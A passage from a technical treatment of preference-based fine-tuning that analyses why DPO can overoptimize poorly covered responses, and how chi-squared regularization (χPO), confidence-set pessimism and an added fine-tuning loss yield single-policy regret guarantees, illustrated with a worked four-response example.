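The proof breaks the tie between r₁ and r₂ against the learner, but this choice affects little beyond the constant in the result. A rule that always prefers r₁ would succeed here but fail in the mirror-image problem where r₂ is true, and the rule must be chosen without knowing which reward is true. Breaking ties at random would halve the chance of a wrong fit. The learner can also fit the wrong reward without a tie. In the one-prompt problem with n = 100, about 27% of datasets contain exactly one comparison that involves a rare response. Rare 1 beats the safe response only 62% of the time, even though its reward is twice as high. Averaged over the possible pairings, that single comparison favors r₂ about 38% of the time, so the learner fits the wrong reward in at least 10% of datasets even if every tie is broken in its favor.

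Using a class of only two rewards strengthens the result in one respect, because a small class normally helps the learner by leaving fewer wrong answers to exclude. But this class also forces the learner to believe that one rare response is excellent. Suppose it also contained the midpoint of r₁ and r₂, which gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. A learner that broke the tie by choosing the midpoint would give the safe response 97% of the time at n = 100 and β = 0.1, with a regret of only 0.003 in the one-prompt problem. A richer class with a cautious tie-breaking rule would therefore avoid the failure that the proof relies on. It would not avoid the failure caused by noise. After a single misleading comparison, the likelihood keeps rising from the midpoint to r₂, so maximum likelihood chooses r₂ even when every mixture is available. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation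 Learning* does not restrict the rewards to a small class, and its learner fails because of the same sensitivity to a few noisy observations.

Regret bounds of the kind defined earlier normally hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the developers choose, so a failure with probability 0.06 that does not shrink with n is enough to contradict such a bound for every δ below 0.06. The 0.06 is also a conservative estimate. In the two-prompt problem, only comparisons on the hard prompt can separate r₁ from r₂, and the chance that none of them contains a rare response is about 37% for n = 100.

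For small β, this construction shows a serious chance of loss, but not a loss on average over many datasets. When the fit returns r₁, the learner gives the excellent response 60% of the time and earns 0.80 on the hard prompt. When the fit returns r₂, the learner earns 0.20. These average to 0.50, which is what the safe response earns, and the fit is right more often than wrong if a coin flip settles ties.

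Raising the reward of the safe response on the hard prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 answers this objection. With n = 100 and ties broken by coin flips, the fit is wrong in at least 17% of datasets, so a learner that follows it earns at most 0.83 on average. The threshold for β becomes a smaller multiple of 1/log n, and ζ must shrink with it, but the average regret is still at least of order 1/log n for every β.

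Another objection is that real policies might not be able to move as far as the construction requires. At β = 0.1, the policy makes rare 2 about 119 times as likely as it was under π_ref. If every candidate policy had to keep its density ratios below 2, the probability of rare 2 could never exceed 1%. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls KL regularization strictly suboptimal to chi-squared regularization in the worst case, but finds that the difference between the two divergences is well controlled when the policy class does not allow large deviations from π_ref. The worst-case claim is based on comparing two upper bounds on regret, and a weaker upper bound could merely reflect a weaker proof. Proposition A.1 supplies the missing lower bound. Restricting the policies does weaken the result, but it does so by assuming that the data cover every candidate, and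 a single-policy guarantee is supposed to hold without that assumption.

The construction also makes the usual assumption that the comparisons come from π_ref, and this assumption favors the penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that it often fails in practice. For instance, the widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from several language models, including GPT-4, but developers use it to train much smaller models. A KL penalty then keeps the smaller model close to its own starting policy, whose likely responses are not necessarily the ones the judges saw.

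### DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data

In the one-prompt problem, training can also make every response in the data less likely. This happens when the data contain only the safe response and the filler, and the fit returns r₂. In the worked example, the safe response falls from 50% to 40% and the filler from 49% to 0.3%. Huang and colleagues show that both probabilities fall whenever β is below 1/(2 log n). The DPO objective does not prevent this, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. The safe response goes from about as likely as the filler to about 150 times as likely, which fits the comparisons, but most of the probability ends up on a response that was never compared.

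Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the restricted class of rewards, which lets the learner extrapolate aggressively to responses outside the data. They connect it with likelihood displacement, a pattern several groups have observed in practice, in which DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the average log-probabilities of both kinds of response fall after DPO even on test data. Since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of other responses must rise when both fall, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports experiments in which the probability moves to responses outside the training distribution.

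Poor coverage is only one possible explanation for likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces it to pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses have similar internal representations in the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several other works also attribute it to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. The four-response problem shows that a wrong extrapolation is enough to lower both probabilities, even without any similarity between the safe response and the filler, so a drop observed in a real model could come from either cause. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* notes that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct, and it finds that displacement can also damage safety training where many responses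 would be acceptable.

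## Chi-squared regularization: how it works and what it guarantees

The softmax policy can follow a wrong reward a long way because it multiplies each response's probability by an exponential factor. With a penalty of β·C^π in place of the KL penalty, that factor grows only linearly in the reward. For a single prompt, the learner now maximizes

Σ π(y)·r̂(y) − β Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

Adding a little probability to a response y changes this total at the rate r̂(y) − 2β·π(y)/π_ref(y). At the maximum, this rate must be the same number λ for every response the policy uses, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the total. A response whose learned reward is below λ gets no probability at all. The solution is

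π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/(2β)),

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

The density ratios must average 1 under π_ref, so λ is at least the average learned reward under π_ref minus 2β. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no density ratio can therefore exceed 1 + R/(2β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 6, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows a ratio of about 22,000. At β = 0.01, the limit is 51 with the chi-squared penalty and roughly 3 × 10⁴³ with the KL penalty.

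The same limit also restricts the policy when the learned reward is right. Suppose π_ref gives a better response 0.1% of the time, and r̂ correctly scores it 1 higher than the alternative. For the policy to give that response half the time, β must be about 0.14 with a KL penalty and about 0.001 with a chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared regularization therefore suits a model that already gives good answers fairly often, but is poor at bringing out very rare ones.

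### The four-response problem again

In the four-response problem with n = 100, suppose again that the fit returns the wrong reward, r₂. At β = 0.1, λ is about 0.109. The filler and rare 1 have a learned reward of 0, so the policy drops them. It gives the safe response 97.8% of the time and rare 2, which is worthless, 2.2% of the time, for a regret of about 0.011. The table shows results for other values of β. All figures for this problem are direct calculations, not published results.

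| β | Safe | Rare 2 | Filler | Regret with chi-squared | Regret with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0.036 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1% | 37% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

When β is 0.22 or higher, chi-squared does worse than KL because it is the stronger penalty and keeps the policy too close to π_ref. Comparing the two at equal β is therefore a little arbitrary. It is fairer to compare them each at its best β, where regret is about 0.01 with chi-squared and 0.08 with KL.

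The second prompt, which ruled out every β for KL, adds much less regret here. On that easy prompt, a softmax policy always puts some probability on the worthless responses, but a chi-squared policy gives them zero probability once β is at most ζ/4. With both prompts and the wrong fit, the lowest regret over all β is about 0.019 for n = 100, 0.0004 for n = 10,000 and 0.000005 for n = 1,000,000, compared with 0.057, 0.013 and 0.0057 for KL.

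This safety lowers the reward when the fit happens to be right. If the fit returns r₁ on the hard prompt, the KL policy at β = 0.1 finds the excellent response and earns 0.80, while the chi-squared policy gives that response only 2% of the time and earns 0.51. A pessimistic method has to give up this sort of gain, because the data are equally consistent with a loss.

### χPO, a change to DPO's link function

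A developer could fit a reward model and then train the policy with the new penalty, but Huang and colleagues wanted the simplicity of DPO, which depends on solving the softmax formula for the reward. The chi-squared formula can't always be solved for the reward. In the example above, the filler would have probability zero whether its learned reward were 0, −5 or anything else below 0.109. We therefore can't compute the reward gap between the filler and the safe response from the policy, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on that gap.

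A more general formula shows how to repair this. Many divergences have the form of an average, under π_ref, of some convex function f of the density ratio. For KL, f(z) = z log z. For the chi-squared divergence as Huang and colleagues scale it, f(z) = ½(z − 1)², which makes it (C^π − 1)/2. If the slope f′ is undefined at zero, the optimal policy for a reward r satisfies

r(x,y) = β·f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

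The chi-squared slope is z − 1, which is an ordinary number at zero, so nothing stops the policy from reaching zero. The KL slope contains log z, which falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero and keeps every probability positive. Huang and colleagues add the two divergences together and call the sum the mixed chi-squared divergence. Its slope is

φ(z) = z + log z,

and they call φ the link function. χPO, short for chi-squared preference optimization, picks the policy that maximizes

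Σ log σ( clip[ β φ(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β φ(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) ] ).

This is DPO with log z replaced by z + log z and a clipping step added. Clipping replaces values above 2R with 2R and values below −2R with −2R. True reward gaps never exceed R in size, so clipping doesn't change them.

The policy behaves like a chi-squared policy at large ratios, where z dominates log z, and like a softmax policy at ratios near zero, where log z dominates. If a response starts at a density ratio of 1 and its reward rises by 1 relative to the prompt's constant, then at β = 0.1, φ has to rise by 10, which takes the ratio to about 8.8. In general, some response must have a ratio of at most 1, where φ is at most 1. No reward exceeds that response's reward by more than R, so φ is at most 1 + R/β everywhere, and so is the ratio.

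The KL term contributes nothing to the pessimism. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when this term is multiplied by any positive number up to 1. The term does affect the policy, though. In the one-prompt problem with the wrong fit and β = 0.1, χPO puts 93% probability on the safe response, 3% on rare 2 and 4% on the filler. Its regret is 0.033, three times that of the pure chi-squared policy, mostly because the KL term keeps some probability on the filler. χPO still makes the safe response much more likely than it was under π_ref, while DPO made it less likely.

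Ratios of whole-response probabilities can be very large, and Huang and colleagues found that they sometimes made training unstable. In their summarization experiment, they therefore tried a link function with z^(1/4) in place of z, so that a ratio of 10,000 contributes 10. The corresponding divergence is between KL and chi-squared in strength. They state that this version also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate, but do not give the proof. *SquareχPO* (2025), a method for robust preference tuning that also limits what the model can reveal about any one person's data, builds on χPO instead of DPO because of χPO's stronger performance.

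### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 makes two assumptions. The set of candidate policies Π must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. There must also be a number V, at least as large as R, such that β φ(π/π_ref) never differs by more than V between two responses to the same prompt. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against every comparison policy π⋆ is at most a constant times

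V e^(2R) √(C^(π⋆)·L/n) + β·C^(π⋆) + V² e^(4R)·L/(β·n),

where L = log(|Π|/δ).

The square-root term is the statistical error in the value of π⋆, which would remain even if the learner knew how well the data cover every policy. The term β·C^(π⋆) is the bias from penalizing π⋆ itself. The term proportional to 1/(βn) is the overoptimization that remains despite the penalty. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization. With β proportional to 1/√(n·C^(π⋆)), both terms are about as large as the statistical error, and the whole bound has the single-policy form √(C^(π⋆)·L/n), up to factors of V and R.

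The proof uses an implicit reward, which Huang and colleagues define from the learned policy as r̂ = β φ(π̂/π_ref). Optimizing χPO's objective over policies amounts to fitting this reward by maximum likelihood. Since Π contains the right policy, the class of implicit rewards contains r⋆ up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons. Standard maximum likelihood results then bound the mean squared error of the clipped reward gap between two responses drawn from π_ref by ε² = 128 R² e^(4R)·L/n.

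The Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier extends this accuracy to any other policy, with the error bound larger by a factor of √C^π. However, ε² measures error in the clipped gaps, while the policy depends on the unclipped ones. The true gap is at most R in size, so whenever clipping changes an estimated gap, the clipped estimate is wrong by at least R. Errors that large must be rare if the mean squared error is small. Each can contribute up to V, and the resulting bound on the average error in reward gaps between π and π_ref is (2V/R)·√(C^π·ε²).

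χPO's objective contains no explicit penalty, so it is not yet clear that its policy is pessimistic. Huang and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a reason to think it is. The learned policy π̂ maximizes the average of r̂ minus the mixed penalty, where r̂ = β·φ(π̂/π_ref) is the policy's own implicit reward. As the probability of any response rises, this regularized objective changes at the rate r̂ − β·φ(π/π_ref). By the definition of r̂, this rate is zero for every response at π = π̂. Because the objective is concave, π̂ therefore maximizes it.

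The lemma is useful when combined with the accuracy of r̂. Together they imply that the policy optimizes a pessimistic objective for a reward that is close to the true reward under π_ref. On its own, the lemma sounds circular, since any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward built to suit it. DPO's policy has the same property with the logarithmic link. The maximum is over all policies, including ones outside Π, so the theorem covers every π⋆.

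The earlier regret argument, which works for any penalty, then completes the proof. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the understatement of π⋆ and gives the square-root term. The penalty on π⋆ gives the bias. Its KL part is at most C^(π⋆) − 1, so including it changes only the constant. The remaining terms for π̂ are a multiple of √(C^(π̂)·ε²) minus (β/2)·C^(π̂), and their difference is at most 2V²ε²/(R²β) for any C^(π̂).

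### What the guarantee costs

The best β depends on C^(π⋆), which developers normally do not know. If they set β proportional to 1/√n without knowing C^(π⋆), the bound grows in proportion to C^(π⋆) instead of its square root. This hardly matters when the coverage coefficient is 2, but it makes the bound ten times as large when the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of bounded rewards, a single β attains the square-root rate for every π⋆, but they do not know how to find that β from data.

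The bound V on implicit rewards forces every candidate policy to have density ratios of at most roughly V/β, which raises the question of whether the theorem assumes all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues reply that removing the policies that violate this limit loses nothing, because the optimal policy for the mixed penalty already satisfies such a limit. The same restriction would not help DPO, whose target policy can have ratios of order e^(R/β). A standard all-policy bound would also be too weak to prove Theorem 3.1. If every coefficient is below V/β, that bound gives a regret of about √(V/(βn)) plus the bias, and this sum shrinks only like n^(−1/3) even with the best β.

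Π must also contain the optimal regularized policy, which changes with β. In practice, this means assuming that some setting of the network's weights represents that policy. Theorists make this kind of assumption about nearly every similar method, and they cannot check it for a real language model.

The factor e^(2R) grows quickly, from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5, where the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. The other constants are also large. For the one-prompt problem, with two candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound that Huang and colleagues prove falls below 1 only after several million comparisons, although the mixed policy's actual regret is already 0.033 at n = 100. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret scales with coverage and data, but not for predicting a particular model's regret.

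Huang and colleagues also analyze the two-stage method, with an explicit reward model and a chi-squared penalty, and show that its bound does not depend on V. They first have to soften the penalty by replacing π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ) for a small η, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1/η. Without this change, the bound would depend on the largest density ratio among all candidate policies, because the learner estimates the average penalty from a finite sample of prompts. The softened method adds an error that shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but these prompts need no human judgments and are cheap to collect.

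Chi-squared regularization can also be applied at inference time, without changing the model's weights. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) does this with a given reward model, using what it calls an "idealized" form of the regularization. Because the density ratios are bounded, one can sample efficiently by drawing responses from π_ref, accepting each with probability proportional to its density ratio, and stopping at the first acceptance. Once λ is known, this takes at most 6 draws on average for R = 1 and β = 0.1, whereas a softmax policy could need thousands.

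All these results rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but real preferences can be cyclic, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. A natural goal in that case is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for this goal. Their proof uses two problems in which the data cover the target policy with a worst-case density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however many comparisons the data contain. An algorithm can't tell whether a policy is unbeaten without knowing how it fares against its rivals, and the data may not cover them. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee if, for any policy, the data cover a response strategy that does nearly as well against it as the best one.

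### Errors that more data would not remove

The χPO theorem attributes reward error to having too few comparisons. A reward can also be wrong because somebody designed it badly or because the network cannot represent what people value. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) allows for errors of any origin. It assumes only that the proxy, which is the reward the learner optimizes, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the behavior of π_ref. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behavior that is rare under π_ref. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than π_ref.

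Let J̃ be the average proxy reward of a policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π_ref. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, for every policy that never does anything π_ref never does,

(J(π) − J(π_ref))/σ ≥ (1/ρ)·[ (J̃(π) − J̃(π_ref))/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ].

For a language model that gives a single response, χ² is C^π − 1. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref. The proxy minus ρ times the true reward then has variance 1 − ρ², and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much its mean can change under another policy. This is the earlier argument with imperfect correlation in place of estimation error.

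The theorem's recommended objective subtracts σ̃·√(1 − ρ²) times the *square root* of χ². The penalty's strength does not depend on any comparison policy's coverage, but it does depend on ρ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. In the one-prompt problem with n = 100 and the wrong fit, ρ is 0.92, yet the KL policy at β = 0.1 chose a worthless response 60% of the time. A high correlation under π_ref evidently does not prevent this. That policy earned less reward than π_ref, so it counts as reward hacking by this definition. For the policy that always gives the safe response, the theorem guarantees a gain over π_ref of at least 0.16, and the real gain is 0.245. The policy that maximizes the recommended objective gives the safe response about 96% of the time.

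The guarantee is relative to π_ref, not a better comparison policy, and it can be too conservative to allow any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every ρ between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy beats π_ref on both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive. Their example for ρ = 1/2 has two prompts. The first comes up two-thirds of the time, and π_ref chooses evenly between a response with true reward 1 and proxy reward 1 and a response with true reward −1 and proxy reward 0. The second prompt leaves no choice of response, and has true reward 0 and proxy reward −1. Always choosing the better response on the first prompt raises the average true reward from 0 to 2/3, but the theorem guarantees no gain. The proxy ranks the responses to the first prompt correctly, and part of the weak correlation comes from the second prompt, where the policy has nothing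 to decide. Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt would remove this obstacle.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated tasks and one language model. For tasks with many steps, they distinguish two kinds of penalty. An action penalty compares what two policies do in each situation, and an occupancy penalty compares how often the policies reach each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to π_ref in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They estimated the occupancy penalty by training a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the occupancy columns show the better of two versions.

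| Task | π_ref | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
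| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Any penalty prevents the collapse that happens without one. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, nearly all the further improvement comes from penalizing occupancy, and the choice of divergence matters little. Chi-squared has a large advantage only in the gridworld, a toy problem, where it beats a policy trained directly on the true reward (8.54). This suggests differences in how well training went also affect the scores.

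The language model experiment is the most direct comparison of KL and chi-squared, since actions and occupancy coincide when the model gives one response. Chi-squared scored 0.13 higher, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs cannot establish that chi-squared is better on average. Its results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that they could exploit it too by optimizing hard enough. They also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which developers cannot do in practice. Their finding that chi-squared tended to do well over a wider range of strengths is more useful to a developer.

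## Pessimism from confidence sets, with and without a KL penalty

With both divergences, a response's rarity under π_ref serves as a proxy for uncertainty about its reward. The comparisons provide more direct evidence of this uncertainty, because they rule out some reward functions but not others. A learner can keep every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then choose the policy whose worst-case value over this confidence set is highest.

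Suppose there are |R| candidate reward functions, and the learner keeps those whose log-likelihood is within log(|R|/δ) of the maximum. For each candidate other than the true reward r⋆, the ratio of its likelihood to that of r⋆ averages 1 over datasets generated under r⋆. By Markov's inequality, this ratio reaches |R|/δ with probability at most δ/|R|. These probabilities sum to at most δ, so r⋆ stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

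Since comparisons reveal only gaps between rewards, the learner measures each policy against a fixed baseline policy, π_base. Let W(π) be the smallest value, over all rewards r in the set, of the average of r under π minus its average under π_base. If r⋆ is in the set and π̂ maximizes W, then

J(π̂) − J(π_base) ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π⋆),

and therefore

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π⋆) − J(π_base)] − W(π⋆).

The right-hand side is the largest amount by which any reward in the confidence set understates the advantage of π⋆ over the baseline. As in the argument for penalties, the bound does not depend on π̂. Unlike in that argument, it has no remainder, because W never exceeds the true advantage.

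### The linear case

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) work this out for rewards of the form θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a known list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, the features could come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed.

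Let Σ be the average, over the n comparisons, of the matrix (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses. Σ records the directions in which the compared responses differed. The paper proves that, with high probability, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

√[ (θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ⋆) ] ≤ f,

where λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible and f is of order √(d/n) if λ is small enough. The confidence set is thus an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is short in directions where the compared responses often differed and long in directions where they rarely did.

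An ellipsoid makes the worst case easy to compute. If φ_π is the average feature list under π and v is a reference list that plays the part of the baseline, then

W(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f·width(π), with width(π) = √[ (φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v) ].

The learner subtracts a margin from the estimated value, and this margin is large when π relies on features that the comparisons barely cover. The regret against any π⋆ is then at most a constant times f·width(π⋆), which is a single-policy guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for d > 6 and enough data, no method can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case.

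Subtracting v can keep the width bounded. In one of the paper's examples, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the second weight, because the first feature is the same for both. With v = 0, the width of a policy that always gives the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with v = (1, 0) it never exceeds 1. The growth comes from uncertainty about the first weight, which doesn't affect the choice between the two responses.

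Their Theorem 3.9 gives a problem with four responses and linear rewards where the greedy policy, which maximizes the fitted reward without the margin, has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The fitted weights do converge in the sense of the inequality above, but that inequality only loosely limits the error in directions that the data rarely cover, and the greedy policy can depend on those directions.

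The greedy policy in this theorem has no KL penalty, so the theorem doesn't settle whether adding one would have prevented the failure. Zhu and colleagues remark that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network, and suggest that their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for keeping the policy close to the original one. The analysis supports avoiding poorly covered responses, but their margin depends on Σ and the KL penalty does not. The lower bound from Huang and colleagues later showed how much this difference can matter.

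### The four-response problem with a confidence set

The earlier one-prompt problem has a safe response, a filler and two rare responses. The true reward is r₁, and r₂ is the wrong alternative. When neither rare response appears in the data, r₁ and r₂ fit equally well, so the confidence set contains both. Always giving the safe response has a worst value of 1/2, while always giving either rare response has a worst value of 0, because one of the two rewards gives it 0. No policy has a worst value above 1/2, so the max–min choice is the safe response, with a regret of zero.

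A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two rare responses ties with the safe response, because it also earns 1/2 under both rewards. The tie is harmless, since that policy's true reward is also 1/2, and even a tiny KL penalty would break the tie in favor of the safe response.

The confidence set also works under noise, which made maximum likelihood fail even with a richer class of rewards. With one alternative to the true reward, a threshold of log(1/δ) is enough, or about 3 for δ = 0.05. Each comparison between a rare response and the safe one changes the difference in log-likelihood between r₁ and r₂ by 0.5. Eliminating either reward would therefore take six such comparisons, all in the same direction. With n = 100, only about two comparisons on average involve a rare response, so both rewards nearly always remain in the set.

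### The same KL penalty with cautious rewards

Pessimism about the reward can be combined with the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and n = 100, the setting in which the softmax policy gave a worthless response about 60% of the time, we can replace the fitted reward with the lowest reward that each response has under r₁ or r₂. This lowest reward is 0.5 for the safe response and 0 for the other three, including both unseen responses. The weight of the safe response is still 0.5·e⁵ ≈ 74.2, but the other three weights now add up to only 0.5.

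The table compares this policy with the earlier one and with the policy that has the best worst case over r₁ and r₂ under the same KL penalty. The figures are direct calculations for data that contain neither rare response.

| Reward used with the KL penalty | Safe | Rare 1 | Rare 2 | Filler | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fit, r₂ | 40.1% | under 0.01% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.30 |
| Lowest reward of each response | 99.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.003 |
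| Worst case over r₁ and r₂ | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.003 |

The divergence and its strength are the same in every row. The KL penalty lacked information about how uncertain each reward is, and a learner with this information does not need a different divergence.

Cautious rewards also remove the dilemma from the second, easy prompt, because β can now be small on both. At β = 0.01 and n = 100, the regret over the two prompts is about 0.00002, compared with 0.057 for the best β when the learner uses the wrong fit.

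The calculation assumes that the rewards of the common responses are known exactly. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyze has to estimate them, and it gives an unseen response an estimated reward of 0 and a margin of 1. If the 200 responses in this problem came with noisy rewards instead of comparisons, the algorithm's margin at δ = 0.05 would be about 0.45 on both the safe response and the filler. These margins nearly cancel in the softmax, so the safe response would still get about 99% of the probability. Ji and colleagues prove single-policy rates for this combination of margins and a KL penalty, though they measure regret on the regularized objective.

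Counting works for four responses but not for a language model, where nearly every long answer has a count of zero. Those answers would all get the same lower bound, so the policy would learn nothing about them. A useful lower bound has to generalize from the responses the judges saw to similar ones, so we again need a confidence set over reward functions, which is hard to compute with. Finding the worst reward for a single policy means retraining a reward model, and the learner has to do this for every policy it considers. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, describe building confidence intervals for neural networks as extremely difficult and call the standard techniques intractable for arbitrary policies.

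### From max–min to DPO with a fine-tuning loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the strict boundary of the confidence set with a price. Their learner chooses the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rewards r in a class, of

α·[ average of r under π − average of r under π_base − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + loss(r),

where loss(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and α > 0 is a weight. (The paper writes this weight as η, which has nothing to do with the η = 1/β of other papers.) One can picture an opponent who picks the reward that makes π look worst, but who has to pay for any misfit to the data. On responses the judges never saw, lowering the reward costs the opponent nothing.

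For this max–min policy, Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee on the true reward. With β = 1/√n and α also proportional to 1/√n, the regret against π⋆ is at most a constant times

[ (1 + e^R)²·(K² + 1)·√log(N/δ) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) ] / √n.

N measures the size of the reward class, and rewards lie between 0 and R. K is a coverage coefficient for π⋆. It is the largest ratio, over the class, of the average error in the reward gap between π⋆ and the baseline to the typical error in the reward gaps in the data. The class can have any shape, as long as it is not too large and contains r⋆. The minimum over rewards provides the pessimism here, while the KL penalty is very weak and contributes only the last term to the bound.

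Neither α nor β depends on the comparison policy, but as a result K appears squared in the bound. If the comparisons and the baseline both come from π_ref, K² is at most C^(π⋆) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The dependence on coverage is therefore no worse than that of χPO when developers set its β without knowing C^(π⋆).

The max–min problem is hard to solve for a language model, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order and look for the reward that minimizes the maximum over policies. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the softmax policy π_r, and the reward minus the penalty is β log Z(x) on average. The quantity to minimize over r becomes

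α·[ −average of r under π_base + average of β log Z ] + loss(r).

DPO's formula for the reward, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, now simplifies the bracket. The two terms with log Z cancel, leaving −β log(π_r/π_ref) averaged over π_base. Since π_ref is fixed, the learner can minimize

DPO loss − αβ·(average of log π over responses from π_base).

The second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to imitate the baseline's responses. In the experiments, these are the responses that won comparisons, so the method amounts to DPO plus imitation of the preferred responses.

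Cen and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same objective. To penalize overly optimistic reward functions, they add to the loss a multiple of the regularized value that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward. Because r is determined only up to a constant, they require it to average zero under a fixed calibration policy, which serves as π_base. They note that the extra term amounts to a second, forward KL penalty that pulls the learned policy towards the calibration policy. Their guarantees cover linear rewards.

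Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the fine-tuning loss with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO drives the second response's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between the first and third, so the policy might give the worthless third response half the time. Adding the fine-tuning loss moves all the probability to the first. Their comparison of gradients also shows that β in DPO changes how strongly each preference pair pushes the policy, while the fine-tuning loss changes the direction of the push.

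### When the order of max and min matters

The guarantee applies to the max–min policy, but the practical method computes the min–max policy. The two coincide if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its rewards. Liu and colleagues need a slightly weaker condition. For any two rewards and any weights, some single reward in the class must do at least as well for the opponent, against every policy, as the weighted average of the two rewards' objectives. Under this condition and a technical one, compactness, the full guarantee also applies to DPO with the fine-tuning loss. Linear reward classes qualify, as does the class of all functions with a given limit on their slope.

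Huang and colleagues object that a class of neural networks generally isn't convex, and their Proposition A.1 shows that the method can fail without convexity. In the four-response problem, the class contains only r₁ and r₂. When the data contain neither rare response, the two softmax policies give the safe response and the filler the same probabilities and differ only in swapping the probabilities of the two rare responses. They therefore have the same DPO loss and the same average log-probability under π_ref, so adding the fine-tuning loss favors neither policy, whatever its weight. Using only the preferred responses as the baseline would not help, because these are all safe or filler responses. The learner may return the softmax policy for r₂, and the earlier lower bound applies unchanged.

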